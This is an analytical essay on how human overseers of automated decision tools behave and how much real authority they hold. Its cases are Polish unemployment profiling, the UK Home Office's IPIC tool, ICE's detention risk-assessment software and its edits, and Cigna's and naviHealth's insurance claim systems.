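Lack of time is one explanation. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. If writing a justification took another five minutes (a guess, since nobody seems to have published a figure), a caseworker who changed a profile would have spent about twice as long on that person. One understaffed office was processing 60 to 70 people a day.

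Caseworkers also had reason to worry about who would read their justifications. The software warned them that it recorded every change of profile, and the ministry could see the changes. Accepting a bad result left no comparable record. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

Local management made a difference too. In many offices the computer effectively made the final decision, while in others staff used its result as one part of a broader assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, attribute the reluctance to override partly to organisational factors, under which they discuss management and working conditions. Caseworkers in two towns could therefore have the same software and formal authority but quite different amounts of real authority.

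The caseworkers in the 2022 study were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it, so automation bias seems a poor explanation for the low rate of overrides. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Many staff therefore did not need training to distrust the computer. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the factors that shape oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human cognition.

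Some caseworkers may have been content with the results. One said a "big plus" of profile III was that "I don't have to take care of them", which left more time for people she could help. Staff at two offices believed most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance. For a caseworker with that view and 234 people to look after, moving someone from profile III to profile II meant extra work now and more appointments later.

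Even in the official guidance, overriding was more a way to catch people who gave misleading answers than a protection for the job seeker. The ministry's handbook told caseworkers they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

The override rate also doesn't capture much of what caseworkers did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in 2022 that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. Their 2018 article describes how this could happen during an interview.

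The ministry advised caseworkers to hide the list of possible answers from job seekers, so people replied in their own words and the caseworker decided which option fitted. Some caseworkers read the questions as written, while others rephrased them. They could skip a question if they thought they knew the answer. If a job seeker said they would move abroad for work, but only for good pay, the caseworker had to decide on the spot whether that counted as willingness.

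Homelessness is the clearest example. It was not among the 22 possible answers to a question about what made it hard for the person to take up work. One caseworker said she chose "too much competition" if the problem was only the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another tried to find out whether a homeless person also had a listed problem, such as poor health. Staff could also make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

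All of these choices could affect the points and therefore the profile. If the caseworker then accepted the profile, the oversight record showed agreement with the computer. Suppose caseworkers openly change 6 results in 1,000 and, by choosing particular answers, move another 40 people into a different profile. They have determined 46 results, but the recorded override rate is still 0.6%. The 40 is an invented figure, because the interviews establish that caseworkers influenced results in this way but not how often.

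An override rate can therefore understate the influence of staff, and it is also an ambiguous measure of their vigilance. But hidden influence is a poor substitute for oversight. The job seeker cannot see which answer the caseworker ticked, and a supervisor who reads the file will find nothing to query. The ministry's data would wrongly show that a homeless person's problem was competition for jobs. The influence also did not always help the job seeker, since a caseworker might use it to put a homeless person in the profile with the least support.

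Some of this was unavoidable, because even a caseworker with no wish to evade the system had to fit a complicated life into a fixed list. But caseworkers had to justify only open changes. This made visible discretion harder to use without restricting the invisible kind, which is roughly the reverse of what an auditor would want.

### Who decided how the points worked

Caseworkers could influence one result at a time, but they had to work with questions and scores that other people had chosen. Officials who deal with the public usually have some discretion, because general rules rarely settle every case. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis argued that when software applies the rules, this discretion moves to the people who build it, such as programmers, data analysts and statisticians, whom they called "system-level bureaucrats". They worried that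 somebody who turns a law into code is in effect writing rules without the political control that applies to legislators.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur tested this idea against the Polish system. They compared the scoring rules with the legislation, studied internal ministry documents and interviewed 12 people involved in the design or the legislation. They agree that the important choices were made during design, but found that the ministry's own managers and officials made most of them, with help from selected job centre staff.

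A team from the ministry and eight job centres wrote the questions, the answers and the first scores through discussion, without statistical analysis. A statistician joined later, only to make the questionnaire more reliable and adjust the formula so that it divided people in proportions already set. The ministry wanted 20% of job seekers in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling parliament or the public. HIIG's figures of 2%, 65% and 33% match neither target, so the formula did not divide people quite as intended.

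The timing also suggests that the technicians did more than interpret a law. The team had a first version with scores by January 2013 and a finished questionnaire that December, but Parliament did not pass the law until March 2014. One participant recalled that the draft law was secret, so the team "did some things a bit in the dark".

The law left room for individual judgement. The statute required only that help be appropriate to a person's needs. The ministry's regulation listed 15 factors to consider but gave them no weights, and a court later read the rules as calling for a flexible assessment of each case. The software replaced that assessment with fixed points. It also added standards that were not in the law. For example, one question was about what people would do to improve their chances, and a willingness to work without a contract counted as a good sign, although Polish labour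 law requires a written one.

Some designers wanted to get around the law. They thought many people registered only for the health insurance and that the statute wrongly obliged job centres to help them. Since the government was not going to change that obligation, the designers could use the algorithm to limit the help these people received.

Judging roughly by the size of their effects, the ministry had more real authority than the caseworkers. Caseworkers' overrides changed 0.58% of results, while the ministry estimated that adjusting the target proportions would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, a share at least 17 times as large. The first percentage is of profiling interviews and the second is of unemployed people, but the gap is too large for that difference to matter much. More overrides also would not have created more training places.

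The study covers one case, which is unusual because the ministry built a simple points system in-house. If it had hired a company to train a statistical model, technical staff would probably have made more of the choices. The core of Bovens and Zouridis's argument still holds, since caseworkers did lose discretion to the people who designed the system, but the study corrects their account of who those people are. If politicians and senior officials hold the power, rules for programmers will not be enough to control it.

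### The ruling that ended Polish profiling

The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules, arguing that job seekers would manipulate their answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, sued and won in 2016, then published the questions and scores. AlgorithmWatch reports that publication helped people understand the system but also let some of them game it, as the ministry had feared.

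Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that it breached the constitution. The main reason was that the minister had specified by regulation what personal data the system could use, when Parliament should have done so in the statute. The Supreme Audit Office, which reviews public spending, separately found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since the rules scored women differently from men and made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in profile III.

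The government could have tried to meet the Tribunal's main objection by moving the list of data into the statute, but it dropped profiling instead. Profiling ended in June 2019, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person* (Flaszyńska, 2020). The Tribunal did not base its ruling on whether caseworkers had any real chance to disagree with the computer. As with Robodebt, the system ended after an outside legal challenge, and its operators' doubts had largely gone unrecorded in individual cases.

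### IPIC and the cost of rejecting a recommendation

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) searches the records of people who may be subject to immigration enforcement and recommends what staff should consider doing next. The International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* says IPIC is powered by AI and handles the cases of roughly 41,000 people facing possible removal. The Home Office says the tool "is not trained" and applies "business rules", which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions. By that account, in this respect it resembles the Polish points system more than a machine-learning model.

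Most of what is publicly known about IPIC comes from freedom of information requests. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, ruled on one of these in its *Decision notice* (2024). According to the Home Office's description in the notice, IPIC produces a list in order of priority, which managers can narrow down. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation. Accepted recommendations take effect only after staff enter the action in the main casework system.

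This is an approval gate, so a recommendation has no effect unless someone looks at it. But the gate applies only to the cases on the list. The Home Office says the tool saves staff from "searching for the next suitable action or record". A caseworker who used to choose which file to open now mostly answers yes or no on files the software has selected.

Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They can also change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance, so they have more time to switch to the tool's recommendation than to switch away from it.

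| | Accepting | Disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | No justification | A typed justification, in a system that registered every change |
| IPIC | No explanation, but staff must enter the action separately | An explanation, and a longer period in which to change one's mind |

Caseworkers have to write an explanation only when they disagree with the software, so disagreeing creates extra work. The Home Office could fairly reply that accepting a recommendation also takes work, since staff must enter the action before it takes effect. But entering an action is part of carrying it out, however the case came to their attention.

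The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones. Staff could still feel pressure to accept recommendations if they have targets for the number of cases they handle. If reviewing a case takes 5 minutes and explaining a rejection takes another 5, someone who accepts every recommendation gets through 48 cases in four hours, while someone who rejects one in five gets through 40. A manager who looks only at volume will think the second person slow. Privacy International mentions "punishing targets and casework backlogs" as a reason officials might approve recommendations without much thought, though it gives no acceptance rate for IPIC.

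Asking caseworkers for explanations discourages arbitrary decisions and can help the people who maintain the rules find faults in them. The Polish ministry also said that its system had made decisions more consistent between caseworkers. But an office could get these benefits without asking only those who disagree to explain themselves. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing no longer guaranteed less work. The office would then learn whether staff who accept recommendations can say why.

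### Privacy International's complaint

Privacy International filed its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the ICO on 18 August 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helps decide how long people on immigration bail must wear a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. If so, it says, some decisions may legally count as fully automated. It also objects that migrants are not clearly told how the tools use their data.

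The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about what IPIC is for. The Home Office says that it does not use the tool to decide whether to issue removal directions, grant bail or set bail conditions, and that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take forward. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations on bail conditions and on deportations, which the Home Office calls "returns". Both descriptions could be accurate if IPIC recommends considering a person's removal and a caseworker later decides whether to order it. Much then depends on how thoroughly that caseworker reassesses the case.

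The Home Office made these statements in 2024, during the freedom of information case and before the complaint. The ICO accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, and its view carries some weight because it had read the withheld documents in full. But it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of them secret, and agreed that publishing those parts could help people avoid enforcement. It did not examine how caseworkers behave in practice.

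Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was investigating the new complaint. Privacy International wants an enforcement notice that would stop the Home Office from processing data with either tool. The group's page on the complaint lists no outcome. After an earlier complaint from the group, the ICO formally warned the Home Office over the GPS tagging of asylum seekers.

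The ICO could learn a good deal from the acceptance rate, the time staff spend on each recommendation and what happens to rejected ones. The Home Office says its own checks consist of an annual review of a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. That may catch a faulty rule or bad data, but it would not necessarily show whether caseworkers notice an unsuitable recommendation. Bad data is a realistic risk. Privacy International notes that Home Office systems have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

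### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The complaint relied on Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which restricted decisions based solely on automated processing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced that article with a more explicit test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate.

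A significant decision that fails the test can still be lawful, but the organisation must tell the person about it and let them respond, contest it and ask for human intervention. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which Privacy International says IPIC processes. These particular safeguards do not apply if the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, so organisations have an incentive to describe their human review as meaningful.

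Under this test, the Home Office can argue that a recommendation about which case to look at next is not a significant decision, or that a person makes the decision. It also says that IPIC uses no profiling. The requirement to explain disagreement is mainly relevant to the second argument. Caseworkers can still reject a recommendation, and giving a short explanation may be a small burden if they have enough time. But when they have a heavy caseload, the requirement could determine which recommendations they review properly.

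Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in a report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. It also calls for an AI bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. These recommendations to the government do not by themselves change the legal test.

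Crick, who advises a government department on science but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission to act on an independent judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available. The Polish system shows why these matter. Many of its caseworkers had formed their own view of the algorithm, and the law let them overrule it, but they lacked the time to write down their reasons and the confidence that nobody would hold overruling it against them.

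## The US detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people for immigration violations, also required staff to explain why they disagreed with its software. They still disagreed in more than a fifth of cases during the first 17 months. ICE then changed the software so that staff would disagree less often.

ICE piloted software called the Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 and launched it nationwide in January 2013. It recommended whether to detain people while their deportation cases were pending. The Obama administration hoped it would steer officers away from needless detention. From June 2017, it no longer recommended release for anyone.

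### How the tool and its two reviewers worked

The tool combined database records with interview answers. DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of ICE's parent department, counted 178 data fields. Of these, 27 concerned the risk of absconding and 20 concerned the risk to public safety. Others covered the arrest, vulnerabilities such as illness or pregnancy, and whether the law required detention.

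The software scored this information and rated each person low, medium or high on both risks. The public safety rating depended on criminal history. The flight rating at first took account of family ties, a stable address and legal representation, according to Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. The two ratings together produced one of four outputs:

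- detain without bond
- detain, but release the person if they pay a bond
- release under supervision
- no recommendation, leaving the choice to a supervisor.

An officer then recorded whether they agreed and gave reasons if they did not. A supervisor read the recommendation and the officer's comments and made the final decision, so the officer's disagreement worked more like a recorded objection.

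The supervisor's sign-off was an approval gate, but it protected people less than a gate usually does because they were already in custody and stayed there if the supervisor did nothing. From August 2013, the tool generated an automatic decision to detain people in expedited removal, a fast-track form of deportation, and ICE let field offices skip the supervisor's approval.

### Most overrides made the outcome harsher

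ICE made 228,095 decisions with the tool between 30 July 2012 and 31 December 2013, and staff overrode its recommendation in 49,861 of them, or 21.9%. This understates how often staff disagreed with the tool, because it made no recommendation in 41,971 cases. Excluding those cases, the override rate was 26.8%.

The inspector general's report gives the final decision for each kind of output:

| Tool's output | Cases | Detained without bond | Detained, eligible for bond | Released |
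|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 64,892 | 66.2% | 27.6% | 6.2% |
| Release | 1,558 | 16.2% | 17.1% | 66.7% |
| No recommendation | 41,971 | 41.9% | 28.6% | 29.5% |

About 87% of the overrides made the outcome harsher. In almost all of these cases, the tool had recommended bond and ICE detained the person without it. Staff overrode 72% of bond recommendations but only 2% of recommendations to detain without bond. The second rate is low partly because Congress has made detention mandatory for some groups.

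Some overrides probably did not involve reassessing the person either. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) draws on documents obtained through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. It reports that during the national launch, ICE told supervisors they could override the tool based on existing local policy on detention and bond. An office that had rarely offered bond could therefore continue that practice.

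ICE could not tell whether its staff were correcting a tool that recommended release too readily or ignoring sound recommendations. According to DHS OIG, ICE headquarters did not evaluate how often people absconded after the tool recommended their release, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had refused to release.

### Changing the tool to match its users

In January 2014 ICE headquarters told field offices that it was changing the tool to better match ICE's priorities and the decisions staff were already making. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) quotes the intended result, a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the tool's recommendations. The new version emphasized criminal records more, so fewer people were rated a low risk to public safety. From January to August 2014 the override rate was 7.6%, which ICE attributed to its changes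 to the tool.

An override rate can fall like this without anyone deciding a case differently. Suppose the first version had recommended detention without bond whenever it actually recommended bond, and staff had made the same decisions. The 42,957 people whom ICE detained against the tool's advice would then count as agreements, and the 21,935 who got bond or release would count as overrides. The override rate would have been 10.9% instead of 21.9%.

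In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an edit like this raises α, the chance that the system proposes what the overseer prefers. Staff get the decision they want with or without the edit, but after it they no longer have to write down their reasons.

ICE told the inspector general that the lower rate reflected recommendations more closely aligned with its priorities, and that some overrides were "even desirable" because supervisors needed discretion. DHS OIG objected that ICE's measures focused on whether the tool matched decisions that officers would have made anyway. The objection is serious because the tool added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview. But some of the original recommendations were impractical because, for instance, they did not factor in whether a local supervision programme had money for new participants. Some of the fall may reflect better advice.

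The rate at which officers dissented from the tool's recommendations sometimes also changed while the same version was in use. Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, during which ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Under version 2.3, dissent fell from about 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, perhaps because officers had grown used to the tool or tired of explaining themselves. Under version 6.3, dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached.

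### Dissent from low-risk ratings

Koulish and Calvo mainly compared how often officers disagreed with the tool when it rated someone a low risk to public safety and when it rated someone a high risk.

| Version | Dissent when rated low risk | Dissent when rated high risk | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (around 2012–2013) | 32.6% | 17.8% | 14.9 |
| 6.3 (from 2015) | 20.3% | 1.7% | 18.6 |

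Officers dissented less often under the later version, but their dissent was much more one-sided. They had been nearly twice as likely to dissent from a low rating as from a high one, and were now about 12 times as likely.

The study then split each gap into a part that could be explained by measured factors, such as flight risk and the office's caseload, and an unexplained remainder. The remainder grew from 4.7 points to 9.9. Koulish and Calvo call it punitive bias, but that term is stronger than the method supports, because officers could see details of a person's history that the statistical model did not include.

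The evidence from September 2016 is stronger. On 26 September, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers dissented from 26% of low-risk ratings over a 44-day period around that date, but from 43.5% the day after the announcement and 53.1% the day after that. The scoring rules did not change during this period, and the risk posed by the people arrested is unlikely to have risen so much in two days.

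Koulish and Calvo also argue that the dissent led ICE to make its scoring rules more punitive. The order of events is consistent with this, since officers objected mostly to low-risk ratings and later versions of the tool produced fewer of them. But the study did not test statistically whether a larger gap in dissent predicted a harsher edit. Its evidence comes from memos, emails and guidance documents, and is strongest for the January 2014 edit, because ICE said that edit was meant to reduce overrides.

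### The bond option goes in 2015

In February 2015 ICE made the next major edit, revising the scoring to reflect enforcement priorities that President Obama had announced the previous November. Community ties lost most of their weight. The flight rating now depended largely on how recently someone had entered the country or received a removal order, and on whether they had abused a visa. In one lenient change, minor traffic offences such as driving without a licence stopped counting towards the public safety rating.

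The tool also stopped recommending bond. Officers and supervisors could still offer it, but in New York they almost entirely stopped doing so. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analysed 20,433 decisions from ICE's New York City office as evidence for a lawsuit. The tool recommended bond in 21% of cases there until 13 February 2015, when it did so for the last time. The office made 1,112 people eligible for bond in 2013 and 559 in 2014, but only 45 in 2015 and one in 2016.

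The office also handled fewer cases, down from 3,920 in 2014 to 1,524 in 2016, and the new priorities probably changed the mix of cases. Neither change explains a fall from 559 people to one. Nationally, staff had followed 28% of bond recommendations in 2012–13. Removing the option therefore matched what staff already did in most of these cases and, at least in New York, seems to have influenced their decisions in the rest.

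### New York before and after June 2017

The tool last recommended release on 5 June 2017. Koulish and Evans trace the edit that ended these recommendations to officers who began dissenting from them in February, soon after Trump took office. Hausman's New York figures for people the tool rated low on both risks are consistent with this account. The row for early 2017 shows the totals up to 5 June minus the 2013–2016 figures.

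| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | ICE released | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 58% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 31 | 79% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0 | 9 | 96% |

In the first five months of 2017, staff rejected at least 117 of the tool's 148 recommendations to release a low-risk person, or 79%. In 2016 they rejected at least 43% of such recommendations. The tool stopped recommending release after 5 June 2017, so the record no longer showed this disagreement.

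The same data suggest that supervisors played a large part in detaining low-risk people after the edit. The tool made no recommendation for at least 271 of the 322 such people, so a supervisor decided their cases. ICE released or offered bond to only 12 of the 322, which means supervisors detained at least 95% of the people whose cases the tool referred to them. Automation bias is a poor explanation, because the tool had rated these people low risk and had not recommended detaining them.

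The Intercept (2020) reported that the algorithm recommended detention for 53% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 97% afterwards. In Hausman's declaration, these are roughly the shares ICE actually detained. Before the edit, the tool recommended release for 69% of low-risk people.

The declaration states that the change in recommendations "precipitated" the change in the New York office's decisions. The timing supports this claim better for the change in bond recommendations than for the loss of the release option. Of all the people it assessed, the office detained 60% without bond in 2014 and 92% in 2015. That share had little room to rise further by the time the release option disappeared, and it reached 99% in 2018.

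### Hausman's study of the sudden change

Yearly figures cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of a new president, new enforcement policies and a different mix of arrests. Because the tool was edited suddenly, Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, could use a regression discontinuity in time, which estimates the release rate just before and just after 5 June 2017 and measures the jump. Officers' attitudes and the people they arrested were presumably much the same a few days either side of that date, but the tool had changed.

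The share of decisions granting release, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Besides removing the release option, ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores and made it refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. Afterwards the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Before the edit, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. (The inspector general's national figures for 2012–13 show officers overriding a third of release recommendations, though these were rare then.) After the edit, the tool recommended detention for people it would previously have referred to a supervisor or recommended for release. If officers had been judging each person independently, they should have become much more likely to override detention recommendations, but the edit made them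 only slightly more likely to do so.

Supervisors offset even the slight increase, because after the edit they became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool and ordered release. A second reviewer who mainly reverses releases guards only against mistaken release, not mistaken detention.

Judges who set criminal bail use similar tools but defer less to advice to detain. In one study that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman suggests that ICE officers behave differently because they lack a judge's independence and answer to their supervisors. The comparison offers some support for this explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of independence from the effects of other differences between the two settings, such as the law on who must be detained.

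### What the estimate covers

The design gives good evidence that the edit as a whole reduced releases. The estimate could be wrong if something else happened at the same time, such as an instruction from headquarters to stop releasing people. It also covers only the period around June 2017, and the effect may have changed later. Hausman's data lack demographic information, so the study cannot show whether the edit affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. The fall in releases also does not show how many of the people detained would have absconded or committed a crime.

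Hausman also could not separate the effect of the new flight-risk scores from that of the new recommendations. This matters because the missing release option may not have been the most important change. In 2012–13, only 5% of the people ICE released had a release recommendation, while 63% had no recommendation.

An agency could halve releases by having its software leave the choice to a person less often. Suppose ICE releases 30% of people when the tool makes no recommendation and 2% when it recommends detention, which is close to the outright release rates for 2012–13. If the tool makes no recommendation in 30% of cases and recommends detention in the rest, ICE releases 10.4% of people. If the share without a recommendation drops to 10%, ICE releases 4.8%, even though staff respond to each output as before. The close match with Hausman's estimate is partly luck, since practice had changed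 by 2017 and New York's supervisors released almost nobody.

In this example, staff override the same 2% of detention recommendations before and after the edit, although far fewer people go free. A low override rate can therefore mean that ICE adjusted the tool to suit its staff, as it tried in January 2014, or that staff followed a tool ICE had adjusted to change their decisions, as in June 2017. An auditor would have to compare outcomes for similar people before and after the edit to tell which had happened. Hausman's study does this for 2017, but ICE's 7.6% figure for 2014 came with no such comparison.

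Koulish and Evans (2021) conclude in *Punishing with Impunity* that ICE officers' punitive use of detention defeated attempts at reform from above. That fits the Obama years, when the tool was meant to restrain officers but headquarters edited it so that they would overrule it less. The 2017 edit is weaker evidence of officers' power, because the new leadership and many officers wanted the same thing. As Bovens and Zouridis would expect, whoever controlled the scoring rules could change thousands of decisions at once. Hausman argues that agencies should make such policy changes transparently, just as they should when no algorithm is involved.

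### ICE's position and the New York lawsuits

Reuters revealed in 2018 that ICE had removed the tool's option to recommend release. ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke then told Vice that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". He also said that the tool could still make recommendations on bond, but in the New York data it had made none since February 2015.

Bourke's statement is accurate about formal authority, because the edit did not take away anyone's right to order release. It is harder to tell who had authority in practice. Hausman's national estimate shows that decisions changed when the software did, so the people who edited it influenced outcomes that officers and supervisors formally controlled. In New York, though, supervisors detained almost all the low-risk people whose cases the tool left to them. ICE's defence therefore describes who decided more accurately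 in New York than nationally, but it also makes the New York office more directly responsible for the result.

The New York data became public because the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for records in July 2018 and, according to NYCLU, sued that December after hearing almost nothing for months. In February 2020, the group and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, filed a second suit against what they called a "no-release policy". They argued that ICE was violating the constitutional right to due process and an immigration law that requires an individual decision about each person's release. They asked the court to declare the tool illegal and to have people reassess the detainees. An ICE spokesperson declined to discuss the litigation with The Intercept.

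The claim is about how staff reached their decisions, so a supervisor's signature on every file would not answer it. If an office has already decided to release nobody, its supervisors can review every case without deciding any of them individually. The law did not require ICE to detain people in many of these cases. In 2018 the New York office denied release to 1,854 people whom it had not marked as subject to mandatory detention.

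According to the lawsuit, the New York office had departed from the tool's recommendation less than 1% of the time since 2017, but immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE detained. The 40% figure provides an outside comparison that an override rate lacks, though it is not an error rate, since judges hear evidence that ICE's reviewers may not have seen. Detainees had no way to appeal within ICE and could wait weeks or months to see a judge. ICE did not tell them how the tool had rated them, so someone with two low ratings could not cite those ratings when asking for release.

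Tech Policy Press reported that the Department of Homeland Security shut down several other AI programs by the end of 2024 but kept ICE's Risk Classification Assessment and Hurricane, a detention scoring program that runs within it. Their listing in the department's AI inventory does not establish whether the assessment can recommend release again, or how often staff have overridden it in 2025 and 2026.

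## Health insurance denials signed by doctors

ICE defended its detention software by pointing out that its officers made every final decision. When critics accuse American health insurers of letting software deny claims, the insurers say the same of their doctors.

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer issues a medical-necessity denial, which is a refusal to pay because the insurer judges that the patient did not need the treatment. A similar rule covers Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people. Staff without clinical training may issue refusals that only apply the terms of the plan. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge ruled that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy.

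Software may therefore approve a claim by itself, but a medical denial must pass through an approval gate, where a doctor has a deciding role. The doctor's signature makes the denial valid. It also serves as the record of oversight, because it implies that a qualified person considered the case.

### Cigna's PxDx list

At Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, a claim typically went to a nurse and then to a medical director, a doctor employed to review claims. Former executives said a denial could cost up to a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small bill was cheaper than refusing it. The legal requirement therefore protected patients with small claims.

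More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, that let its doctors deny claims without reviewing each one. ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that did not match the list and sent them to medical directors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the list, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

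According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The former doctor's estimate implies a lower figure of 0.2 seconds per claim. At either rate, a doctor would not have time to open a file.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours every weekday would have had less than 10 seconds for each claim. At five minutes per claim, reviewing them all would have taken about five years of full-time work.

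Patients could not tell this from the letters. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one saying that Cigna would not pay for a $350 blood test because it was not "medically necessary". The test had confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found it justified, and Cigna paid.

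Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished any doctor for refusing to sign, but the process gave doctors little reason to refuse. They would first have had to open a file, which the system did not require.

The officials who chose what to put on the list had most of the real authority over these denials, although the doctors who later signed them had formal authority over each one. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test that it was then paying for in every case, without review. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim, and it added the test.

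### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they deny payment rather than care. Muney added that the list targeted unneeded or even harmful care, that patients could appeal, and that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

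Some of this is convincing. A list can approve claims as well as reject them, and nobody outside Cigna knows how many it approved. But Cigna was already paying for every nerve test without review, so adding that test to the list could not have sped up any approvals. Muney's point about hiring is an argument against the legal requirement, which exists so that a doctor looks at the claim.

A former executive who helped conceive the programme said that colleagues had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors would have difficulty complying with state law if they were rubber-stamping the software's output.

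### How nH Predict set a discharge date

UnitedHealth's system is harder to judge, because its doctors may well have read patients' files. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, managed care in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres for several Medicare Advantage insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, forecast how long a patient would need to stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients.

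Ross and Herman (2023) reported in a series for the health news site STAT that a case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, gathered the patient's records, ran the algorithm and recommended either more care or an end to payment. One of naviHealth's doctors then made the final decision. Case managers could therefore only recommend a longer stay, and former case managers said that the doctors turned down most of these requests.

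A doctor's denial could closely follow the algorithm's forecast. The algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth doctor cited that number in concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17, although she could not yet dress herself or get to the bathroom alone. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

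It is less clear what the doctors saw. In 2021, case managers complained that one doctor kept cutting off coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said that it knew of no such complaints and trained its doctors to read every document in a case. Ross and Herman give no figure for how long a doctor's review took.

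### Targets for staying close to the forecast

naviHealth also measured how far its case managers departed from the algorithm. Internal documents show that in 2022 it expected them to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast days. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days between them.

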